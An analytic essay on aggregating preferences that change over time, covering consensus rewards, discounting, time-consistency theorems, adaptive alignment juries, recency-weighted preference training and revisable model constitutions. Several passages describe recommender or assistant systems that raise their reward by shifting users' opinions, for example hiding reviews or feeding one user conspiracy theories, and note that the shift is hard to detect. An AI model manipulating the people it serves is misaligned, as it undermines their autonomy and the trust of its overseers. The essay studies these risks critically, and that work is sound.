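Some rewards pay for agreement directly. One of the rewards that Parkes and Procaccia suggest for MoveOn gives 1 point when the chosen cause is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three members rank three causes as follows:

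- Member 1: x, y, z
- Member 2: y, z, x
- Member 3: z, x, y

Majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so there is no Condorcet winner and every choice earns 0. If member 3 moved x above z, x would beat both y and z, and choosing it would earn 1 point each period. With a discount factor of 0.9, 1 point per period from the next period onwards is worth 9 points now. The system can therefore gain up to 9 points by choosing whichever cause will change member 3's mind.

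The reward makes sense for MoveOn, because a campaign is much more powerful when millions of people unite behind it. The reward also requires only a majority, so the system gains nothing by converting the remaining members. Parkes and Procaccia mention unanimity as another notion of consensus, but if the reward required that, the system would receive nothing until the last dissenter gave in.

Boutilier and Procaccia, in *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability*, use a more gradual reward, which counts the members whose first choice wins each round. When the system picks option x, each member either keeps their ranking or moves to the nearest one with x on top, and the further away that ranking is, the less likely the move. They prove that always choosing x is worth

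n / (1 − γ) − Σ dᵢ(x)

where n is the number of members, γ is the discount factor and dᵢ(x) is the distance from member i's ranking to the nearest one with x on top. The best policy picks the option with the smallest total distance, which balances "nudging" the group towards agreement against pleasing people now.

Suppose the cooperative holds a weekly film night. Of its 100 households, 55 rank comedy first, then drama, documentaries and horror. The other 45 rank drama first, then documentaries, horror and comedy. Distance is the number of swaps between neighbouring genres that a household needs to move the genre shown to the top of its ranking. With a factor of 0.9, always showing comedies scores 1,000 − 45 × 3 = 865 points, and always showing dramas scores 1,000 − 55 × 1 = 945. The system should show dramas, although most households prefer comedies, because the comedy fans already rank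 drama second and are therefore easier to convert.

Few people would object to this, since drama is everyone's first or second choice. Boutilier and Procaccia chose the way preferences shift so that familiar voting rules would be the best policies, not because they were proposing to steer anyone. But the formula doesn't depend on why some members are easier to convert. If the comedy fans came to prefer drama because the system had hidden the good reviews of comedies, the score would be the same.

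The cooperative could check whether its system is shifting opinions by letting it send messages about the courtyard to only 50 randomly chosen households and surveying everyone before and after. If each rating is typically off by two points, as in the earlier example, the difference between the two groups' average changes would typically be off by about 0.6 points by chance. A real shift would have to be larger than about 1.1 points to stand out clearly. The playground leads mixed use by one point, so a shift too small to detect could decide how the courtyard is used. Neighbours also talk to each other, which would spread the effect to both groups and make it even harder to detect.

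### Teachers, therapists and personal trainers

Some influence is welcome. Carroll and colleagues point out that influencing people may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. To show how hard it is to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence, they describe Diana, who is lying tired on the couch scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she rates nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

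Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the numbers must treat them the same way. Anyone who thinks the cases differ has to point to something the model leaves out.

One difference is that Diana presumably has energetic days without the trainer, while Bob might never have become a conspiracy theorist without the system. We could therefore trust a new standard only if the person sometimes reaches it unaided, but this rule would exclude many standards people acquire through education, since few people come to enjoy algebra without a teacher.

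Another possible test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. The false claim about a booking fails, and so does advice that leaves out the risks of smoking. Lessons and therapy usually pass. But openness isn't enough, because Bob could know exactly what the system was doing and still be drawn in.

Agreement in advance may matter more. People who see a therapist, for example, have usually asked for help in changing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent preferences about being changed, and suggest that adding them might help to capture autonomy. Advance agreement wouldn't settle every case, since pupils rarely ask to go to school. Unambiguous desirability doesn't handle schooling any better, because a bored ten-year-old's objection would be enough to rule out a lesson.

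Judged by openness and agreement together, the courtyard case is fairly clear. A summer with movable play equipment will change what some residents want, but they can vote on the trial beforehand, they know its purpose, and the equipment is removed before they decide. If the system instead chose which articles about playgrounds each household saw before the survey, and its score depended on the answers, residents would have agreed to nothing and might never find out. Even the trial may change the preferences of households that voted against it, and the cooperative can't claim that they agreed to that.

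## Whether group decisions can stay consistent without looking back

A group's ranking can also reverse just because some members are more patient than others, even if nobody has influenced the members and none of them has changed their mind.

Suppose two households share a savings fund that can give each of them either 1 point of value in year five or 1.5 points in year six. One household is perfectly patient, with a discount factor of 1. The other has a discount factor of 0.25, so each year of delay cuts a point to a quarter of its value. The system that manages the fund gives the two households equal weight and adds up their discounted values.

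| Judged in | Payment in year five | Payment in year six |
|---|---|---|
| Year zero | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Year four | 1.25 | 1.59 |
| Year five | 2.00 | 1.875 |

In year zero the system plans to wait for the larger payment, and in year four it still does, but in year five it pays out at once. Yet the patient household always prefers to wait, and the impatient one always wants the earlier payment. In year zero, both dates are so distant that the impatient household hardly cares which one the system chooses. By year five it cares a great deal, so its preference outweighs the patient household's.

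Kulkarni and Neth's long-run objective avoids this problem by using a single discount factor for the whole group.

### Impatient now, patient later

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give a similar example with a couple called Constantine and Patience, whose daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. Offered 10 points each today or 15 each tomorrow, they take the 10, because the discounted totals are 20 and 19.5. If both offers are delayed by a day, the totals become 13 and 13.35, and they prefer to wait for the 15. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of members' utilities has this present bias if it puts positive weight on members with different discount factors. The impatient members' values shrink faster with delay, so the patient members have more influence over how the group ranks distant options.

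Giving the whole group the average discount factor, which is 0.625 for the two households, would stop the ranking from ever reversing, but the system could then overrule both households at once. Suppose the fund can pay each household either 1 point a year for three years, starting now, or 1.2, 0.2 and 1.7 points over the same years. The patient household prefers the uneven payments by 3.1 to 3, and the impatient one prefers them by 1.36 to 1.31. With a factor of 0.625, the even payments win by 2.02 to 1.99, so the system would choose the option both households like less. Jackson and Yariv's slides for *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2012) show the same problem with a different example.

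In *Social discount rate*, Hayashi and Lombardi (2020) replace the usual unanimity requirement with one they call "consensus Pareto". The group then chooses a single discount rate by a generalised form of median voting.

Jackson and Yariv also prove, more generally, that if members' discount factors differ, any collective utility function that respects unanimity must either be time-inconsistent or follow a single member's preferences. Voting on whole plans doesn't solve the problem, because majorities can prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A.

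### Zuber's theorem

Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, asks when a group can ignore the past altogether. Suppose that its objective respects unanimity and is time-consistent, and that what happened in earlier years makes no difference to how it ranks the remaining options. Zuber proves that this is possible only under strict conditions:

- **Additive utilities.** Each member's utility must be a sum of separate values for each period. This excludes Klassen and colleagues' diner, who wants dessert only after a main course.
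- **A linear combination.** The group must multiply each member's utility by a weight and add up the results. This excludes Freeman and colleagues' rule of multiplying people's totals, which depends on how much each person has already had.
- **A shared discount rate.** If the ranking must also look the same from every date, all members must have the same constant discount rate.

The savings fund meets the conditions on utilities and on how to combine them, since the system only adds up points, but it fails because the households discount at different rates. Zuber thinks real people's preferences are unlikely to meet the conditions.

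Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, use "time invariance" for the easily missed requirement that the ranking look the same from every date. A time-invariant group measures time from the date of each decision, as the system did when it gave both households equal weight in year zero and again in year five. Time consistency only requires that the best plan today still be the best plan tomorrow. Millner and Heal argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency also includes time invariance. A group that gives up time invariance can be consistent without a dictator.

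In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked people to choose payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of these "social planners" showed a present bias and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. But as Millner and Heal point out, participants made one-off choices between fixed streams of payments. They never had to return to a plan partway through, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stuck to it.

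### Carrying the old weights forward

To stay consistent, the system has to multiply each household's weight by that household's own discount factor every year. If γᵢ is member i's discount factor and wᵢ(0) is their weight at the start, their weight in year t is

wᵢ(t) = wᵢ(0) × γᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼ(0) × γⱼᵗ

where the sum in the denominator runs over all members and makes the weights add up to 1. These weights apply to members, whereas Pettigrew's apply to one person's selves at different times. For the two households they are as follows.

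| Year | Patient household | Impatient household |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With the weights for year five, waiting wins by about 1.50 to 1.00, as it did in year zero. But by then the impatient household has almost no say. Smaller differences in patience have the same effect more slowly. If the factors were 0.95 and 0.9, the less patient household would have 37% of the weight after ten years and 16% after thirty.

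Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, reviews standard economic models in which members divide goods among themselves, and remarks that under any efficient plan, everyone except the most patient member eventually starves. The impatient members in those models chose to eat more early on, whereas the impatient household in our example got nothing in exchange for its lost influence, because the fund pays out only in year five or six. A fairer arrangement would have let it trade some of its later influence for something it wanted in year zero.

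The new weights depend on the date but not on anything that has happened since year zero. A system that adds up utilities therefore needs to store only when the group made its plan and what weight each member had then.

### A system that puts off work

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that serve several people or pursue several goals. One example is an agent that values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Adding up the two discounted values gives:

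| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

A standard reward function can't prevent this, because it scores each step without reference to earlier ones, and the best plan requires the agent to know whether it has already played. Pitis proves that when goals have different discount factors, no such function can combine them consistently while ranking two options equally whenever every goal does, so the reward has to depend on history.

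The remedy is to add a weight for each goal to the agent's state and update it at each step using that goal's discount factor. After a day of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing for one more day 2.68, so the agent starts working. If the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on how much time has passed. Pitis also allows the discount factors to vary with the situation and the action, in which case the agent has to keep track of what it did.

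Pitis doesn't think a group should always accept this tradeoff. Under full consistency, preferences in the first period determine all later decisions, even though people's preferences change. He therefore proposes historical discounting. At each step, the system mixes the weights carried forward from the past with new weights based on present preferences, in proportions η and 1 − η.

In his test of the idea, the agent gradually stops wanting to play every day and comes to value playing now and then. If η is 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by its first-day preferences. If η is 0, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth only 2.64 by the same measure. If η is 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. That is worth 3.11, only 3% less than when η is 1, and the agent still ends up acting on its later preferences.

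Historical discounting also works quite well for the savings fund. Suppose η is 0.9 and the group uses the patient household's discount factor. The impatient household then has about 11% of the weight in year five instead of 0.1%, and the system still waits for the larger payment. It would abandon the plan only if η were below about 0.25. Pitis calls the choice of the group's discount factor a normative question and leaves it open.

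### The ant and the grasshopper

So far the system has needed the date but no record of what anyone received. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, argues that groups should often consider what people received too, and uses Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper to explain why. Each has 2 units of food in summer. The ant eats 1 and stores 1, while the grasshopper eats both. In winter only the ant's unit is left, and the grasshopper is hungry.

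If the group looks only at winter, it will probably split the unit equally. The ant then gets 1 in summer and 0.5 in winter, and the grasshopper gets 2 and 0.5. To be consistent, the group would have had to approve this outcome in summer, when it would have looked plainly unfair. Letting the ant keep its food avoids the problem, but that's hard to justify without mentioning what happened in summer.

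Hayashi argues that a group needs a reason in winter to think an outcome good, beyond having approved it in summer. He calls a group that carries out its summer plan only because it approved it then a "slave" of the past. He therefore wants the group to apply the same form of judgement at every date, but to give each person a weight that depends on what they have already had. In one family of rules, this weight falls exponentially as the person's past utility rises.

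Suppose utility equals the amount of food eaten and winter counts as much as summer. With a moderate concern for equality, the ant enters winter with 73% of the weight and the grasshopper with 27%. The best division gives the ant the whole unit, so each ends up with 2 units in total. But if the first mouthful in winter keeps the grasshopper alive, it is worth far more than an ordinary mouthful, and the same rule would make the ant share.

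The conflict doesn't depend on differences in patience. In *Time-consistent fair social choice*, Miyagishima (2023) considers two people with the same preferences. Al had 20 units of consumption in the first period and will have nothing afterwards. Bill had nothing in the first period and will have 10 units in every later period. A rule that always helps whoever will be worst off from now on would transfer 2 units per period from Bill to Al.

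With a discount factor of 0.5, Al's lifetime total is 20 and Bill's is 10. The transfer changes these totals to 22 and 8. But two people could also have totals of 20 and 10 if both had 8 in the first period and then received 12 and 2 in every later one. Reaching 22 and 8 would then mean taking the poorer person's last 2 units in every later period and giving them to the richer one. A consistent group that respects unanimity has to treat the two cases alike because everyone's lifetime utility is the same in both, so it can't always help the person who is worst off from now on. Miyagishima's own rule gives priority to whoever has the worst whole life, measured from the starting date.

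This may be too harsh on Al. Miyagishima cites philosophers and economists who think people shouldn't have to live in poverty because of their past choices. Someone who agrees and also wants to respect unanimity has to accept some inconsistency.

### Who was there at the start

Whether consistency is worth its drawbacks may depend on whether the group still has the same members. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal sums on their 60th birthday. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who ignored the past would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, and so do I.

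Millner and Heal contrast this with a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. In each period, the citizens then alive decide how much to extract. Millner and Heal expect each generation to weigh its own members' views afresh, since past and future citizens take no part in the decision. They are predicting what would happen, and don't claim that it would be right.

Carrying old weights forward can produce strange results when new members join a housing cooperative. Suppose a household joins the savings fund in year five with the same discount factor as the impatient founder, 0.25. If it enters with a full share, equal to the patient household's, it has 1,024 times the founder's weight, although the two want the same thing. If it takes over the weight of an impatient household that has left, it has almost no say because of a plan it never agreed to.

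## Updating a system already in use

Nobody in the cooperative knows in 2026 how much say a household that arrives in 2031 should have, or how often current households will change their minds before then. The members could agree on a procedure for revision instead of trying to settle these questions in advance. They would decide when the system will collect preferences again, from whom, and what it will do with the answers it already has.

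Members who disagree about how much the 2021 survey should count may still agree to hold another in 2027, and regular revision can correct mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. But choosing an update procedure still means deciding whose preferences count. If the system discards its data at each update, old preferences count for nothing, and if it adds each new survey to the earlier ones, old preferences count as much as current ones. Procedures therefore differ mainly in which earlier data they keep. None of them can undo building work, so in the cooperative they matter most for recurring decisions, such as heating, lighting and the use of the common room.

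### A jury that changes over time

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth summer project had succeeded in building AI, given it their own values, and seen it spread as widely as language models have now. Repeating the whole training process whenever values shift would prevent this, but it costs so much that developers would put it off. Freedman's cheaper method has three stages:

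1. A large group of people compares pairs of answers. From these comparisons, the system learns a few shared reward components, V₁ to Vₖ, and a set of weights for each person. Person n's reward model is the weighted sum Rₙ = wₙ₁V₁ + … + wₙₖVₖ.
2. When a decision comes up, a language model proposes several options. A jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
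3. Later, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. The system leaves the components alone, works out the newcomers' weights and adds their models to the pool of possible jurors.

Suppose the components for the courtyard are room for children, quiet and room for cars. A playground scores 2, −1 and 0 on these, and a car park scores 0, −1 and 2. A household with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 1 gives the playground a total of 0.3 and the car park 1.9. After the household has twins, its weights become 1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the playground's total rises to 1.9 and the car park's falls to 0.5. The system has to relearn only three numbers. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights.

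Nobody can survey future people, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the past. The components were six moral concerns from a modern questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose typical weights by hand for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Three quarters of the 16th-century people were traditionalists, and 70% of the 21st-century people were progressives. The fitted models ordered 86% to 91% of pairs of answers the same way as the person's true weights did.

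Juries of 30 then voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases. When a third of the jurors came from each century, the rules agreed on only one question of three. On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury usually picked the 16th-century jury's answer under two rules and the 20th-century jury's under the other two. It never favoured the 21st-century jury's answer to any question.

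The hand-picked weights largely explain this, since about half of the mixed jury were traditionalists or conservatives. But the result also points to a weakness in the basic method. Because the method adds new jurors without removing old ones, the latest generation can be a minority on every jury.

Freedman's "sliding-window jury" deals with this by keeping only the jurors recruited in the last ω periods. If the population's values move by at most δ per period, a juror recruited j periods ago is out of date by at most jδ. Averaging over the window gives the last term in Freedman's bound on the distance between the jury and the present population:

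distance ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

Estimation error comes from fitting each juror's weights imperfectly, and sampling error comes from having a limited number of jurors. A longer window adds jurors, but their preferences are older on average.

The same reasoning works for average ratings. Suppose the cooperative asks ten different households each year, and ratings typically differ from the average by two points. With a one-year window, the average is typically off by 0.63 points. If opinion drifts by 0.1 points a year, a three-year window is best, with a combined error of about 0.47 points. If it drifts by 1.2 points a year, as the playground's rating did between 2021 and 2026, the cooperative should use only the latest year.

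The bound holds whether people change their minds or new people replace them, so it applies widely. But this also means that the window drops a resident's answer from six years ago even if they still hold the same view, just as it drops the answer of someone who has moved away.

### What relearning the weights leaves fixed

The components never change, so the system can't represent a concern they leave out. Suppose that after several hot summers, households start to care about shade, which hardly mattered to anyone in the first survey. They now prefer the garden, but the system has no component for shade, so it infers that they value quiet. It might then recommend a quiet garden without trees.

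Freedman's bound compares the jury with the closest approximation to people's values that the components allow, so it doesn't include the gap between that approximation and their actual values. The experiment couldn't reveal this gap either, because Freedman built the people of all three centuries from the same six concerns. Freedman acknowledges that researchers have validated these concerns across present-day populations but not across time.

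The questions also come from the original survey, and jurors can only choose among options that the language model proposes. The cooperative could check for missing components by holding back some of each new participant's answers and testing how well the fitted model predicts them. If predictions get worse from one survey to the next, the cooperative should also relearn the components.

### Giving recent choices more weight

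A gentler alternative to a window is to let old answers fade. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that standard training treats an outdated answer as equal to a fresh one, so a real change of preference looks like random error in the data. Their method multiplies each answer's influence by a discount factor γ for every period of age. It chooses the reward function r that minimises

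L(r) = −Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) × log σ(r(xᵢ, aᵢ, T) − r(xᵢ, aᵢ′, T))

Here T is the present, and tᵢ is the date on which someone preferred answer aᵢ to answer aᵢ′ for question xᵢ. The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Setting γ to 1 gives the standard method.

Suppose ten households a year compared the playground with parking from 2021 to 2025, and 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 of them preferred the playground. With only two options, minimising L makes the predicted share equal to the weighted share of past choices. With equal weights, in 2026 the system predicts that 42% prefer the playground, so it would choose parking. The prediction rises to 50% with a factor of 0.8 and 65% with a factor of 0.5, well below the 80% recorded in 2025.

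Son and colleagues apply the formula to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's reward depends on how much more likely the new model is to give it than a fixed reference model is. In a simplified theoretical setting, *ATLAS* (2026) finds that the error from using a fixed reference can grow in proportion to time as preferences drift, and that regularly replacing the reference can slow that growth.

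Son and colleagues say that preferences change because of new information, a different mix of people answering, or social and cultural influence. The formula treats all of these alike. It would give the same extra weight to answers from a sunny week, or to opinions that the system itself had produced. It also discounts older answers even when the person still holds the same view, so a resident who answered in 2021 and has not changed their mind counts for less than a neighbour who answered last year.

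They acknowledge that their method involves a value judgement. They class it, using Carroll and colleagues' terms for training objectives, as partly "privileged reward", because it treats present preferences as the most important, and partly "initial reward", because people will use the finished model later, when those preferences are in the past.

Son and colleagues tested discounting on preferences that drifted artificially. In one test, answers to questions about global issues shifted step by step from typical American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. A version of Llama 2 trained with discounting predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard training. When preferences flipped suddenly and late, the gap reached 20 percentage points, and when nothing changed, discounting did no harm. But in some of the sudden-change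 tests, they set the discount factor using the date of the change, which a real designer wouldn't know. Their formula gives 0.91 for a change halfway through 100 periods and 0.77 for one at period 80.

### Forgetting only what has changed

People rarely change all their preferences at once. A household that no longer wants parking may care as much about step-free access as it did in 2021, but a single discount factor reduces the weight of both answers equally. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a method that forgets selectively. It keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When a new error exceeds that average, the method lowers its confidence about the features behind the failed prediction and keeps its confidence about the rest. It also tries more alternatives with that user until its predictions improve.

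This method was tested on choosing among answers from 21 language models for 1,500 people, with simulated changes in preference. It scored 4.0 points higher than always choosing the current favourite, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that use windows or discounting. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always choosing the current favourite.

The method reacts quickly because the latest error makes up 70% of the running average. Suppose the average is 0.1 and a user clicks the wrong button, causing an error of 0.8. The average jumps to 0.59, then falls to 0.25 and 0.14 if the next two errors are 0.1 again. One mistake therefore leads to only a few unnecessary experiments, but a user who often answers inconsistently would cause many more.

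*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes inferring what people want from recent choices supplied with each request, without retraining. Old preferences then carry over only if somebody includes older choices among the examples. Choices alone may not identify the right preferences, so the method also uses how long people took to choose.

### What an outdated record does to people

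So far, a system with old data has simply served people badly. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, model a further effect, in which an assistant that relies on an old picture of its user holds the user back. Each person has their own assistant, and three quantities change over time: the person's values V, the assistant's record of those values M, and the values E that would suit present conditions. In the simplest version, they change at each step as follows:

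change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The alignment strength α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its record, w is how fast the person learns from conditions, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its record.

Some of the results are analytical, meaning that they follow from the equations. If conditions change at a steady speed, the person ends up a fixed number of steps behind them:

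lag = (1 + α/λ) / w

The table uses a learning rate w of 0.05, the default in the paper's simulations.

| Alignment strength α | Assistant's update rate λ | Person's lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

Any fixed α above zero increases the lag, and Tomašev and colleagues prove that the combined error of person and assistant always grows with α. Faster updates offset the stronger pull of a higher α.

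In these equations, the person always adapts eventually to a single sudden change in conditions, as long as both λ and w are above zero. With λ at 0.1, closing half the gap takes about 14 steps without an assistant's pull, 25 with an α of 0.1, and 80 with an α of 0.5. But if the assistant never updates its record, lock-in is permanent, and with an α of 0.5 the person never closes more than 9% of the gap.

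The paper also derives that outdated assistants slow down a whole society when its conditions respond to what people value, for example because institutions follow public opinion. If institutions adapt to people as fast as people learn, conditions move at half the speed of outside change when assistants exert no pull, a third when α equals λ, and a seventh when α is five times λ.

Other results come from simulations, mostly of 1,000 people who have assistants but also copy their neighbours and change a little at random. Recovery from a shock took longer as alignment strength rose, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. After an extreme shock, a group with an α of 0.5 was still poorly adapted 120 steps later, when the run ended. Given the equations, the group was probably recovering very slowly rather than permanently trapped.

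Tomašev and colleagues also simulated adaptive alignment, in which the pull weakens as the person falls further behind conditions and returns once they catch up. This let people move away from their old values, but the assistant's record stayed near those values and later pulled them back. Results were best when the pull weakened and the assistant also updated faster.

The system has to measure how far a person's values are from the ones that suit present conditions, but if it could do that, it would hardly need to ask anyone's preferences. Tomašev and colleagues accept that real systems would have to use proxies. They also concede that their model assumes change is for the better, whereas an attachment to older values may protect people when a society starts to abandon human rights. The simulated population never gains or loses members, so the model leaves out how norms change as one generation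 replaces another. The assistant's influence on people's values also stays the same even when they stop trusting it and use it less.

### Written principles that keep the losing side

Some developers train models on a written list of principles, called a constitution. In one extension of the DeepMind model, a fixed constitution draws different communities towards the same values even if they have no influence on one another. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose rules for revising such documents, with a publicly run Danish language model as their example. Citizens can propose or challenge a provision at any time, and a committee of citizens and developers gives each provision one of three labels:

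- A settled provision has no serious objections.
- A contested provision has a main text and one or more minority texts, with a record of who supports each and why.
- An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question open, for example because the answer depends on which country's law applies.

A disagreement counts as contested only if it survives informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and belongs to a recognisable group of people. The committee that writes the main text also writes the minority texts, because a separate author might write them badly. At each review, a minority text can become the main one.

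Unlike the other procedures, which carry over old answers, this one carries disagreements from one edition to the next. Suppose the cooperative's constitution gives children's play priority in the common areas, and a minority text gives priority to quiet. If by 2031 most households want quiet, they already have a reasoned draft. If the same group's position appears as the minority text in every edition, anyone can see that the group keeps losing. A preference such as a former wish for parking would disappear once no group still defended it.

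A system still has to decide how to act when a label is contested. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that it could present both positions, follow the main text by default, or ask a person. Whichever it does, it can't keep the common room both quiet and noisy on the same evening.

A simulation of the procedure had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. Some citizens proposed harmful provisions or flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement. The target was for at most 10% of the adopted text to be harmful. At least 95% of runs met this target until 55% of citizens proposed harmful text or 80% filed false claims. The false claims caused harm by creating a backlog. Even with no harmful proposals or false claims, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, and the committee had adopted only 77% of the harmless proposals.

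This robustness depends heavily on the assumption that all developers are honest. When at least three quarters of citizens were bad actors, a committee with no developers adopted almost entirely harmful text, while one with 75% developers adopted almost no harmful text. In the cooperative, the developers' seats might belong to the company that sells the software. Giving it three quarters of the seats would protect residents from each other but leave them with little say. The simulation also made a fifth of settled provisions immune to later challenge, so a bad provision could become permanent once adopted.

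### Have developers revised their principles with public input?

The best-documented revision is of the constitution for Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Beltoft and colleagues compare two versions. The 2023 version was a list of short rules that drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules DeepMind had written for its chatbot Sparrow. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a long document that gives reasons for its guidance (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026).

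Beltoft and colleagues find this direction "troubling". Outsiders can no longer easily adopt or replace one part of the text, and the text's authority now rests on the company's own arguments. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the same change, because a model trained to use judgement should in principle handle new circumstances better than one trained on fixed rules.

The public's role in such updates is less clear. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* credits many people inside and outside the company, and several Claude models, but consulting contributors does not give the public a vote. Beltoft and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, as evidence that developers can collect principles from a varied public. Anthropic later added one principle from that experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

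Developers can learn less about what to write from a much larger survey. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work, which is useful to know but wouldn't help a committee choose between two versions of a contested provision.

### Too slow or too fast

Discounting has a natural measure of memory, h = 1/(1 − γ). A factor of 0.5 gives a memory of about two periods, and 0.95 gives about twenty. For one standard forecasting method, *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) proves a limit on the total error whose main terms are proportional to

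dT / h + hP

where d is the number of quantities to estimate, T is the number of periods and P is the total drift. The first term is the cost of having too little data, and the second is the cost of using stale data. Their sum is smallest when h = √(dT/P), so four times as much drift halves the best memory. Son and colleagues' recommended discount factor follows the same rule.

To use this rule, the designer must already know the drift that the surveys are supposed to reveal. Similarly, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that no fixed rate of trying alternatives is best both when preferences are stable and when they shift, because experiments waste effort if preferences are stable but speed up recovery if they shift.

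Leaving a system unchanged has risks too, because Keswani and colleagues found that models of people whose answers are unstable can become less accurate within days. But fast updates also follow moods and make manipulation easier. If five annual surveys have equal weight, the latest one supplies 20% of the total, and a campaign would have to shift it by 25 points to move the combined result by 5. If each survey counts half as much as the next one (a factor of 0.5), the latest supplies 52%, and a shift of about 10 points is enough. If the system itself caused the shift, as when it showed Bob conspiracy theories, an update only reinforces the system's own influence.

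How often a system updates and how far each update can move it are separate choices. The cooperative could survey households every year but change a policy only when two surveys in a row favor the same change. This would filter out the effects of most sunny weeks and short campaigns, but the cooperative would react to real changes a year late. The system could adjust the heating every day, because a wrong setting does little harm and residents complain within hours.

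### Who controls the dates, the questions and the list of members

A manager who can choose the date of a survey can wait for the school holidays. The cooperative could fix the dates years ahead and let any 20 households call an extra survey so that the manager can't ignore a sudden change.

Control over the questions is less visible. For the new jurors, Freedman used a language model and manual selection to find topics on which values probably differ between centuries, such as gender roles and religion. Asking only about expected changes will miss unexpected ones, like the wish for shade, so some questions should come from members and others from a random draw. Freedman warns that if designers aren't open about how they choose the jury, the questions and the voting rule, a process that looks democratic could hide unrepresentative results.

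The list of members determines whose answers the system is meant to match. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat this choice as separate from how a system should handle disagreement, and show how an overall match can mislead. Suppose half the households are families, and 80% of them want the common room open late, compared with 20% of the other households. A model that swapped these two figures would still predict the correct total of 50%. An updated system should therefore pass the test for each group as well as for the whole building, although figures for small groups are less reliable.

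Somebody also has to decide whether the list includes tenants, teenagers, carers who visit daily and households that have paid a deposit but not yet moved in. The cooperative can't settle this by a vote without first deciding who may vote. Beltoft and colleagues accept that every founding procedure has this problem, and ask founders to be honest about who designed the procedure and on what authority. The cooperative could start with the legal members, publish the list, and let anyone left out ask to be added before the next survey.
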